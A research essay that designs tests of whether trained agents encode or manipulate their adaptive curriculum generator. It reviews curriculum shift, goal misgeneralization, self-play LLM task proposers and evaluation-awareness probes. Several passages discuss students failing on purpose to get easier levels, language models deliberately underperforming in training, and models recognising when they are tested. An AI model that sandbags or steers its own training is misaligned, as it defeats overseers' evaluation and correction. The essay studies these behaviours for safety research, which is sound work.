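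To test selection among students, the experimenter would reward each episode separately and add population-based training. Each student needs its own generator. If they shared one, a student's failure would make the levels easier for every student, so selection wouldn't favour the one that failed. The program should select students by their return on the generator's levels in one condition and on a fixed set of test levels in another. Steering should appear only in the first condition, since failing can't make fixed levels easier. A researcher who trains several students and keeps the one with the highest training return may also select for steering, because that student may owe its score to an easier curriculum.

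If steering arises in a third of runs, as cooperation did with Q-learning, the chance that it appears in none of them is 13% with five runs and 4% with eight. The experimenter should report each run separately, because an average could hide that some students almost always fail the first level while others almost never do.

### Steering without knowledge, and knowledge without steering

A student can influence its future tasks without representing the generator. Krueger and colleagues' agent has one adjustable number and no observations, so it has nowhere to store a model of how its actions affect later rewards. It cooperates because selection kept the values that coincided with high reward. Similarly, a student trained on three-episode trials could learn to fail every first level because trials in which it did so earned more reward. It would need to recognise the start of a trial, but not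 to encode why failing helps.

A better test for knowledge of the generator would vary its rule. The generator could make levels easier after a failure in half of the trials and harder in the other half. The student would first play a few levels with forced results to observe how the current generator responds. If it then failed on purpose only when failure made levels easier, its hidden state would have to contain information about the rule. This still wouldn't show that the student represents the generator's objective, because it could behave this way just by remembering whether the last failure led to an easier level.

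A student that never steers may still know something about its generator. For example, a student with lasting memory that is rewarded for a single episode might predict the next level's difficulty perfectly and use the prediction to prepare. It would still solve the first level, because failing would lower the only reward it is trained on. Even a student rewarded for the whole trial may not steer if later rewards are discounted too heavily, or if during training it rarely fails the first level and then does well on the easier ones that follow. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between an incentive that exists, one that a training method can lead a learner to follow, and one that the learner actually follows.

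The test is also meant to evaluate learning algorithms rather than finished models, according to *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a follow-up post by one of the researchers. A finished student could fail it for other reasons. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers whether language models could deliberately underperform during training to influence what they learn.

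## Transfer to task distributions that do not adapt

An experimenter can also test a student without a generator, by freezing the student's weights and drawing levels from a fixed distribution that does not respond to its performance. If two groups of equally skilled students behave differently on these levels, their training probably caused the difference. Whether we should expect a difference depends on how much a student can find out about a level while playing it.

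### Where a shifted curriculum changes the best policy

Curriculum-induced covariate shift, the gap between the levels in training and those in the real world, is often harmless. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues worked out when it matters. Let P̄(θ) be the real-world probability of level θ, and P(θ) its probability under the curriculum. Suppose the student has the history τ so far and will follow policy π from now on. Its expected return in the real world is an average over the levels it might be in:

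V̄(π | τ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ)

Bayes' rule gives the weights in this average:

P̄(θ | τ) = P̄(θ) · L(τ | θ) / Σ_θ′ P̄(θ′) · L(τ | θ′)

Here L(τ | θ) is the probability of the history on level θ. Neither L(τ | θ) nor V(π | τ, θ) depends on how common the level is, since both are conditioned on the level. To get the expected return under the curriculum, we only need to replace P̄ with P.

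Now suppose the history rules out every level except one, θ*. L is zero for all the others, so only one term remains and P̄(θ*) cancels. The expected return is V(π | τ, θ*) under either distribution, and the best policy is the same. (The 2022 derivation sets L(τ | θ*) to 1. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang's thesis, corrects this to any value above 0.)

The cancellation works only if both distributions include θ*. A student may be unprepared for a kind of level that its curriculum never supplied, even if it can see the whole level. The XLand agents that walked into a pit with no way out are a likely example.

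If more than one level remains possible, the curriculum changes the odds between them. Suppose a sign in each level points to the correct fruit 90% of the time, and the apple is correct in half of real levels but in 80% of training levels. When the sign points to the banana, the apple has a 10% chance of being correct in real levels and a 31% chance under the curriculum. If both fruits earn the same reward when correct, the banana is the better choice either way. A shift therefore changes the best policy only if a relevant parameter remains uncertain and the shift is large enough to change which action is best.

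### The fruit task

In Jiang and colleagues' Stochastic Fruit Choice, the student has 250 steps to get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, before choosing between an apple and a banana with no cue to which is correct. A correct choice earns 3 for the apple or 10 for the banana, and a wrong choice earns nothing.

In the main experiment, the apple was correct in 70% of real levels. Always eating the apple therefore gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and always eating the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. If q is the probability that the apple is correct, the apple is the better choice when 3q > 10(1 − q), or q > 10/13 ≈ 0.77. A curriculum only has to raise the share of apple levels from 70% to 77% to make the apple the better choice in training, even though the banana is better on real levels.

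Students trained for 200 million steps, with ten runs per method. Robust PLR did worst when it controlled both the rooms and the correct fruit. Students trained with domain randomization levelled off at an average return of about 1.0. A variant called naive grounding did best. In this variant, robust PLR still chose the rooms, but the program drew the correct fruit at the real rate of 70%. These students solved levels with more rooms and learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the end.

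Grounding helped less when the apple was correct in 50% or 30% of real levels. This fits the derivation, because the curriculum would have to shift the odds much further to make the apple the better choice.

The students trained with domain randomization saw the correct odds throughout training, yet they also did not consistently eat the banana. A student may therefore eat the apple because it trained on shifted odds or because it did not learn the task. An experimenter should first check that a comparison student trained at known odds makes the choice those odds favour, and then analyse only episodes in which a student reaches the fruit.

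### Inferring the odds from choices

The odds a student assumes are the odds that would make its choices optimal. One choice reveals little about them. The apple is the better choice when its chance exceeds R_B/(R_A + R_B), where R_A and R_B are the rewards for the apple and the banana. If the apple's reward is 3 and the banana's is 10, eating the banana shows only that the assumed chance of the apple is below 77%. Choices at several pairs of rewards can narrow this down, because the threshold depends on the rewards. The choices in this table are illustrative.

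| Apple reward | Banana reward | Apple is better above | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 77% | Banana |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | Banana |
| 3 | 5 | 63% | Apple |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | Apple |

This student acts as if the apple is correct between 63% and 70% of the time. If apples were correct in 66% of its logged training levels, its choices match its curriculum. If that share varied during training, the experimenter should compare the 63% to 70% range with the share in several training periods, because recent levels may have influenced the student more than early ones.

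We can't run this test on the students that Jiang and colleagues trained. The rewards were always 3 and 10, and the students' observations didn't include them. A student with fixed weights can't respond to a reward it receives only after choosing, so changing the rewards at test time wouldn't change its choices. The test requires students that see both rewards before choosing and that trained with varying rewards. The program should draw the rewards at random, independently of the correct fruit, because a generator that controlled them could make high banana rewards a clue that the apple is correct.

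Even then, a student could memorise a choice for each pair of rewards, so some pairs should appear only in the test. The fruits should also be equally far from the student, or distance could affect its choice.

The value function gives a rougher estimate that doesn't require varied rewards. If a student trained with rewards of 3 and 10 is about to eat the banana and its value function predicts a return of 5, that implies a 50% chance that the banana is correct. This works only if the value function is accurate, which the experimenter can check on students trained at known odds.

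### Driving on black ice

The second experiment by Jiang and colleagues put the icy road into a car-racing simulator. A car can neither accelerate nor brake on an icy tile, and the student can't see the ice. For each track, the program drew an ice rate from a distribution with a mean of about 6%, so most tracks had little ice. The student's network had no recurrent memory, so it had little way to estimate the ice rate from the tiles it had already crossed, and any general expectation about ice had to come from its weights.

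After five million training steps, the researchers tested the students on replicas of Formula One tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. A student earned up to 1,000 points for covering the track and lost 0.1 points per time step, so a negative return means it covered very little of the track. The table gives the average return and standard error over ten runs. SAMPLR is the researchers' correction for the shift.

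| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Students trained with robust PLR met less ice per tile than those trained with domain randomization or naive grounding. Because ice makes driving harder, we might expect the opposite from a generator that maximises regret, with more ice and overcautious drivers. The researchers think the students met less ice because tracks without it allow higher returns, and regret tends to grow with the return available.

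An experimenter who guessed the level distribution from the generator's objective would therefore have looked for the wrong trace. A log of the supplied levels isn't quite enough either. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that a student's experience changes with its policy, even if the level distribution is fixed. For example, a car that leaves the track early never reaches the ice further on. The log should record both the ice on each track and the ice the student drove over, which is what Jiang and colleagues measured.

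The returns are weaker evidence of a trace than the exposure figures. On the real distribution, robust PLR scored 75 points less than naive grounding, a gap of more than three standard errors, and the two methods differed only in whether the generator controlled the ice. Robust PLR scored only 38 points less than domain randomization, or 1.2 standard errors, and made half as many weight updates. It also had the lowest average in every row. Expecting too little ice could explain these scores, but so could having learned less about driving in general. Measuring each student's speed on dry tracks would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a student that expects little ice should approach corners faster than an equally skilled student that expects more.

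### How SAMPLR corrects the odds

Naive grounding keeps the hidden parameter at its real odds, but the generator can no longer give the student extra practice on ice. SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the generator choose icy tracks and corrects what the student learns from them. In the driving experiment, each training step worked as follows:

1. The program counted the icy and dry tiles the car had crossed and used the counts to update the real-world distribution of ice rates.
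2. It copied the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redrew the ice on all the tiles ahead from the updated distribution.
3. The student chose an action, and the second simulator calculated the reward and the next state.
4. The student learned from this simulated step, and PLR used it to score the track.

Before the car crosses any tiles, the expected ice rate is 1/16, or about 6%. After i icy tiles and d dry ones, it is (1 + i)/(16 + i + d). For example, after four icy tiles and six dry ones, the expected rate for the next tile is 5/26, or about 19%. Even if the generator chose a track with 60% ice, the student learns from a next tile that is icy 19% of the time, which is the average rate after the same history in the real world.

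Jiang and colleagues proved that a policy optimal for these corrected steps is also optimal for the real distribution, after any history that occurs in training. SAMPLR scored as well as naive grounding on the real distribution, and significantly better than the other methods at ice rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. SAMPLR requires knowledge of the real distribution and a simulator that can return to an exact state, and each run took 42 hours instead of 24. In the fruit task, the method is equivalent to naive grounding because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward.

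The researchers compare SAMPLR to off-belief learning, a method for cooperative games that trains an agent as if its partners had followed a chosen policy, whatever they actually did. SAMPLR similarly trains the student as if the generator had drawn the hidden parameters from their real-world distribution.

This makes SAMPLR a useful control for the choice test. A student trained with SAMPLR trains on levels chosen by an adaptive generator, but the odds it assumes should match the real ones. If the student appears to assume the curriculum's odds in the test, either the test or SAMPLR's correction is faulty.

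### When a rare kind of level determines the goal

A curriculum can also have a lasting effect on students that see the whole level and have no memory. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied such students in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one environment, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. A student could learn to go to the cheese (the true goal) or to the corner (a proxy goal), and only mazes with the cheese somewhere else distinguish the two.

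Jiang and colleagues' derivation implies that how often these separating levels occur shouldn't change the best policy, as long as some do. But training finds only approximately optimal policies. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one maze in 1,000 separates the goals. A student that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can stop at this policy. A generator that maximises regret would give this student mostly separating levels, because it fails on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the minimax regret solution is also within ε of the best return on any distribution of the available levels. The guarantee is weaker for students that can't see the whole level, because even the best policy may then have some unavoidable regret.

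The experiments used one environment with cheese in the corner, one with cheese that usually sits on a dish, and a maze in which the mouse uses up keys to open chests. In the third, opening chests earns reward, but keys are usually scarce, so a student may learn to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, then tested every student on 256 levels, almost all of them separating levels.

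With domain randomization, students in the corner and key environments followed the proxy goal until levels that separate it from the true goal made up about 10% of training. In the dish environment, 1% was enough for students to follow the true goal. The regret-based methods needed fewer of these levels. In the corner environment, all of them produced students that went to the cheese at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero.

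Results were less reliable when the generator had to estimate regret from the best return so far on a level. In the key environment, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization, probably because students rarely achieved a high return by chance on separating levels. A generator that scored levels by negative return failed altogether. In the corner environment, about 80% of the levels on this generator's list were unsolvable for most of the training distributions, and its students performed poorly even on ordinary mazes.

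The researchers also checked that failures on the test came from pursuing the proxy goal. Students that missed the cheese could still navigate, since they did well on ordinary mazes and still reached the corner. This is good behavioural evidence that a generator's choice of levels can determine which goal a student pursues. How the student perceives the level also matters. In the dish environment, six input channels marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. When the researchers reduced the dish to one channel, even domain randomization became fairly robust with only a small share of separating levels.

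The results don't show that a student knew anything about its generator. The regret-based generators usually raised the share of separating levels, and students trained with domain randomization also learned the true goal when that share was high enough. Training a yoked student on the recorded levels would show whether the share alone explains the result, but the study didn't include this control.

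More training can help distinguish this kind of trace from the kind in the fruit task. In the dish environment, when 0.1% of levels separated the goals, students trained with domain randomization gradually stopped following the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps weren't enough for them to match most of the regret-based methods. If the apple is the better choice under the curriculum, more training should reinforce a preference for it.

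### A transfer protocol

The experimenter should test every student on the same three sets of levels, with its weights fixed and its memory cleared before each level. Otherwise, a student that keeps its memory between levels could learn how often each kind of level appears in the test, which could mask the effects of its training.

The first set comes from domain randomization. The program should draw the hidden parameter independently of the visible layout and at several known rates, as in the ice experiment. Changing one feature at a time also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places, then mapped where each student succeeded. The maps showed cheese positions where students failed, which an average return would have hidden.

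The second set replays a frozen curriculum, meaning levels recorded from a generator over a short period late in training. Each student should play levels from its own generator and from other students' generators. A student that does badly even on levels from its own generator may not have learned the task well enough for its other results to be informative.

The third set consists of human-made levels that no student saw in training, such as the Formula One tracks. No generator chose these levels to exploit a student's weaknesses, although human designers have habits of their own. Test levels can also be so hard that all students score near zero, which would make differences between them hard to detect. Jiang's thesis reports that ACCEL students averaged between 0 and 0.12 on six extremely difficult levels from POET, a method that evolves levels together with specialised agents.

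The experimenter should record choices as well as returns, as the following example shows. Two students are equally good at reaching the fruit, but student A always eats the apple and student B always eats the banana. The shares are illustrative, and the rewards are again 3 and 10.

| Test levels | Apple is correct | Student A's return | Student B's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's frozen curriculum | 85% | 2.55 | 1.50 |
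| B's frozen curriculum | 45% | 1.35 | 5.50 |
| Domain randomization | 70% | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Human-made levels | 50% | 1.50 | 5.00 |

Student A earns a lower return on three of the four sets, but its choices show that it is just as capable. It acts as if apples were correct more than 77% of the time, which matches its logged curriculum. The experimenter would need to find the same pattern across several training runs to attribute the difference to the curriculum.

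### Why a trace is not a model of the generator

Matching choices like these would support the claim that a student encodes its training distribution. They wouldn't show that it represents the generator's state or objective, because any process that supplied the same levels could produce the same choices. Good transfer doesn't even show that the curriculum was adaptive, since Gilewicz and colleagues also found it after training on random easy terrain.

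A student's choices can depend on the generator's objective as well as on the level distribution. Suppose a generator controls only which fruit is correct, and a student eats the apple with probability x. A correct apple is worth 3, a correct banana is worth 10, and the wrong fruit is worth nothing. The student's regret is then 3(1 − x) on apple levels and 10x on banana levels. These regrets are equal at x = 3/13, about 23%, where a generator that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing one kind of level over the other. A minimax adversary instead minimises the student's return, which is 3x on apple levels and 10(1 − x) on banana levels. These returns are equal at x = 10/13, about 77%.

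In both games, the student has a reason to change its choices unless the apple is correct in 10/13 of the levels. Both generators therefore supply that share at equilibrium, but one student eats the apple 23% of the time and the other 77%. Testing on fixed levels could distinguish these students, although real training may never settle at the equilibrium, as the constant switching under robust PLR suggests.

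Even this difference wouldn't show that either student has a model of its generator. Each student needs only a fixed probability of eating the apple, which training could produce without the student encoding why that probability works. A student that did represent its generator's objective would also anticipate how the generator responds to its results. But on a fixed distribution the next level never depends on those results, so the test can't distinguish this student from one with only the fixed probability.

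## When the student is a language model

The students so far started with random weights, so whatever they learned about a generator came from training on its curriculum. A pretrained language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including descriptions of adaptive curricula. Its generator is often a language model too, and sometimes the same one.

### Systems that write their own tasks

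Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. Each task combines a program, an input and an output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. For the first two kinds of task, a training round works as follows:

1. The model receives a few of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to propose a different one.
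2. Python runs the proposed program to get the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model, now as solver, attempts the task several times, which gives a success rate p.
4. The proposer earns 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer.
5. Both rewards update the shared weights.

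The paper describes the proposer's reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that the solver almost never solves.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a base model with separate weights, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger always gets the same prompt, which asks for a new competition-style maths problem. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half the answers match, minus a penalty for problems whose wording overlaps with others in the batch. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those with p between 0.3 and 0.7. The Solver trains on these, with its own most common answer counted as correct, and the cycle repeats.

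Nobody checks the Solver's majority answers during training, so this generator is rewarded for disagreement among the Solver's answers rather than for difficulty itself. The answers can disagree because a problem is hard or because it is badly worded. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

Several systems from 2026 vary this design. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, a Judge, which scores answers to tasks that may have no single correct answer. The table compares J-Zero with the two systems from 2025.

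| System | Weights | Proposer's main reward | Tasks the solver trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Shared | 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1 | All valid new tasks |
| *R-Zero* | Separate | 1 − 2\|p − ½\| | Those with p from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| *J-Zero* | Separate | 1 − the solver's average score | Those with the widest spread of scores |

J-Zero's Challenger gets the highest reward for tasks that the Solver always answers badly, but the filter tends to discard these tasks because their scores barely vary. The filter is part of the generator, and it may shape a student's experience more than the Challenger's reward does.

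*Learning What to Practice* (2026) introduces a generator that keeps a list of the recurring causes of the solver's errors and bases new questions on them. The list would make a good label for the generator's state because it is explicit and an experimenter can log it.

### What changes for the tests

A base model may predict that harder problems follow a run of correct answers because textbooks are arranged that way. If the model makes the same prediction after training, that is evidence that it represents the generator only if the base model didn't already make it. Probes have a similar problem. A base model probably already distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, so when the generator selects by difficulty, a probe for the generator can succeed by detecting difficulty alone.

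Generated text may also carry stylistic marks of the model that wrote it. Zhao and colleagues removed comments from the programs that started their task list but not from later ones, so comments could reveal a program's source. R-Zero's repetition penalty measures overlap in words, not meaning, so the Challenger can avoid it by rewording. Two generators could therefore pose similar problems in different styles. I found no study that measures how strong these marks are in self-generated tasks.

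When the same network proposes and solves problems, it trivially contains the generator, since giving it the proposer's prompt makes it the generator. Experiments still need to test whether the network uses its knowledge of the generator while solving. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which also shares weights between the two roles, claims that knowledge transfers between them, but this could just mean that writing problems is good practice for solving them.

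Most tasks contain everything the solver needs, so knowing who wrote them helps little. The exception in Absolute Zero is writing a program from examples, because infinitely many programs fit the same examples. A solver that knew which programs its proposer tends to write could guess better, though normally a short description of the program also narrows the choice. An experimenter could remove the description and compare the solver's success on its own proposer's programs with its success on equally difficult programs from another run. Doing better on its own proposer's programs would suggest that the solver uses what it knows as a proposer, but it could also result from having trained on similar programs.

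Zhao and colleagues trained a comparison model that still proposed tasks but was trained only on the solver's reward. It averaged 45.4 on coding and maths, against 46.8 for the full method. If this model shows the same advantage on its own programs, the proposer's reward didn't cause that advantage.

Huang and colleagues compared shared and separate weights for the problem-setter and solver. With separate weights, the average maths score rose to 49.1 after three rounds, while with shared weights it peaked at 47.3 after one round and fell to 45.6 by the third. The shared model's majority answers were also less accurate from the start, at 63.4% against 71.0%. The researchers suspect that having one model set and solve the problems makes it overconfident. The result doesn't show that the solver recognises its own problems, because a network trained for two jobs may do each of them worse.

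Separate weights don't remove the problem entirely. R-Zero's Solver starts as an exact copy of the Challenger, so at first it could write the same problems if given the same prompt.

### A record of training order

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a language model can retain information about its own training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on random aliases for 16,000 famous people, split into six groups, with five passes through each group before the next. Probes on the fine-tuned model could distinguish aliases seen early in training from those seen later. Probes on the model before fine-tuning scored only 50%, so the aliases themselves did not indicate when they appeared in training.

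The record persisted through 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, after which a newly fitted probe was still about 63% accurate. The record seems to reflect how recently the model trained on each group more than the order in which the groups first appeared, because retraining on an early group moved that group's average activation to the "most recent" end.

The directions that encoded training order were roughly parallel across four fine-tuning runs with different aliases, and the researchers suspect that the base model already had this direction. A probe can therefore detect new information along an existing direction, so an experimenter should measure what the base model encodes about each task instead of looking for a feature that only training could have created.

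The model could also learn to report the record. The researchers fine-tuned a model that had been trained on two groups in turn to say which group an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of aliases not included in this fine-tuning.

None of this shows that the model represents an adaptive generator, because the researchers fixed the order of the groups in advance and nothing the model did could change it. But the finding points to a confound. If a generator supplies harder tasks as training goes on, a probe for the generator's stage might only detect how recently the model trained on similar tasks.

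### Probes for whether a model is being tested

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. They built 480 probes from six data sets and 80 layers, and kept the best layer for each data set. Their main probe had an AUROC of 0.816, which is the chance that it ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random prompt from ordinary use. Random probes scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The 0.816 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer using the same data.

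They also instructed the model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Editing the activations along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. So although the probes were accurate, there was little evidence that their directions control behaviour.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested the layout explanation on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ordinary probe was trained on benchmark questions and users' chat prompts, which differ in layout as well as purpose. The balanced probe was trained on prompts for each purpose in both layouts. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt "evaluation".

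| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe detected layout. Rewriting chat prompts in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it. The balanced probe looks much better, but it may have learned to recognise ShareGPT, because all the deployment prompts came from that collection and the evaluation prompts came from others. The reasoning probes of Sahoo and colleagues could similarly succeed by recognising a question's source.

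*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of more closely matched prompts, with the same task, style and length within each pair. One prompt in each pair reads like a user's request for help and the other reads like a test, for example because it mentions a benchmark. The probe may therefore detect that wording.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would only show that the model encodes a property of the current prompt. If an evaluation doesn't choose its next question based on the model's answers, it has no adaptive rule for the model to represent.

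### An adapted test

The experimenter fine-tunes copies of one base model under two generators that differ only in their objective. The student and generator have separate weights, as in R-Zero, so that the student doesn't contain the trained generator. The tasks are programming problems checked by Python, as in Absolute Zero, so that p, the student's success rate on a task, means the same thing under both objectives. One generator scores a task by 1 − p, or 0 if the student never solves it, and the other by 1 − 2|p − ½|. At a success rate of 10%, these scores are 0.9 and 0.2. Both generators should use the same filter, and it should keep tasks this hard, which R-Zero's filter would remove.

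A small model is enough for a pilot. R-Zero raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 16.8 to 27.4 in the first round. Scores eventually fell at every model size tested, so it is best to compare students before that decline.

Each prompt should list the student's recent tasks and results to give it a memory. A learned proposer changes too slowly to respond to a handful of results, so the program should choose the next topic itself, with probability proportional to the topic's score. The student also needs a reason to anticipate that choice. For example, the program could require it to pick one of two help sheets before seeing the next task.

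Suppose the student has solved 1 of 10 text-processing tasks and 5 of 10 sorting tasks, and the experimenter then supplies a record in which the student solves five more text-processing tasks. The table gives the probability that the next task is text processing in this example.

| Generator's score | Before | After five successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 64% | 55% |
| 1 − 2\|p − ½\| | 17% | 44% |

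As in the tyre test, successes push the two generators' choices in opposite directions. The experimenter gives identical records to both groups of students, the yoked students and the untrained base model. The experimenter then fits a probe to each model's activations to predict which topic the model expects next, using the model's choice of help sheet as the label. If the base model expects a change of topic after five successes, both groups may inherit that expectation. The opposite shifts that would support claim 4 should therefore be measured relative to the base model.

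The tasks in these records need a paraphrase control. The experimenter takes equal numbers of tasks from both generators, matched for topic, length and success rate. A model that trained with neither generator then rewrites them all in one style, which for programs includes renaming variables and removing comments. The experimenter runs Python to check that the answers haven't changed. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which a language model writes seven versions of each test prompt and a probe picks the one that looks most like ordinary use. In this control, the experimenter should pick a version at random, because using a probe to pick could bias the test in that probe's favour.

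Two checks can show whether the rewriting worked. A text classifier trained on the rewritten tasks should identify the generator no better than chance. The experimenter should also read a sample of the tasks for anything the rewriting added by accident. In the layout study, some rewritten prompts contained answers, and removing these raised the share that the ordinary probe labelled "evaluation" from 55–70% to 94–95%.

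Finally, the experimenter compares the probes with what the model reports. After each record, the model is asked which of two tasks is more likely to come next. The question shouldn't mention curricula or training, because the model may then repeat what it has read. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same concern about asking a model whether it is being tested. If the reports are poor, the experimenter can fine-tune a copy of the student to answer the question for some topics and test it on others, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with aliases. Fine-tuning the copy to say which generator trained it wouldn't work, because it would only learn to repeat one answer.

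| Result on paraphrased tasks | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Probe and reports no better than the base model's | No sign that training added knowledge of the generator |
| Probe better than the base model's, reports not | The student encodes something it doesn't report |
| Reports better than the base model's, probe not | The probe used the wrong layer or form |
| Both better than the base model's | Training added information that the student can report |

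Better reports after the extra fine-tuning show only that the student can access the information. Editing the original student's activations, as in the fruit task, would show whether it normally uses the information to pick a help sheet.
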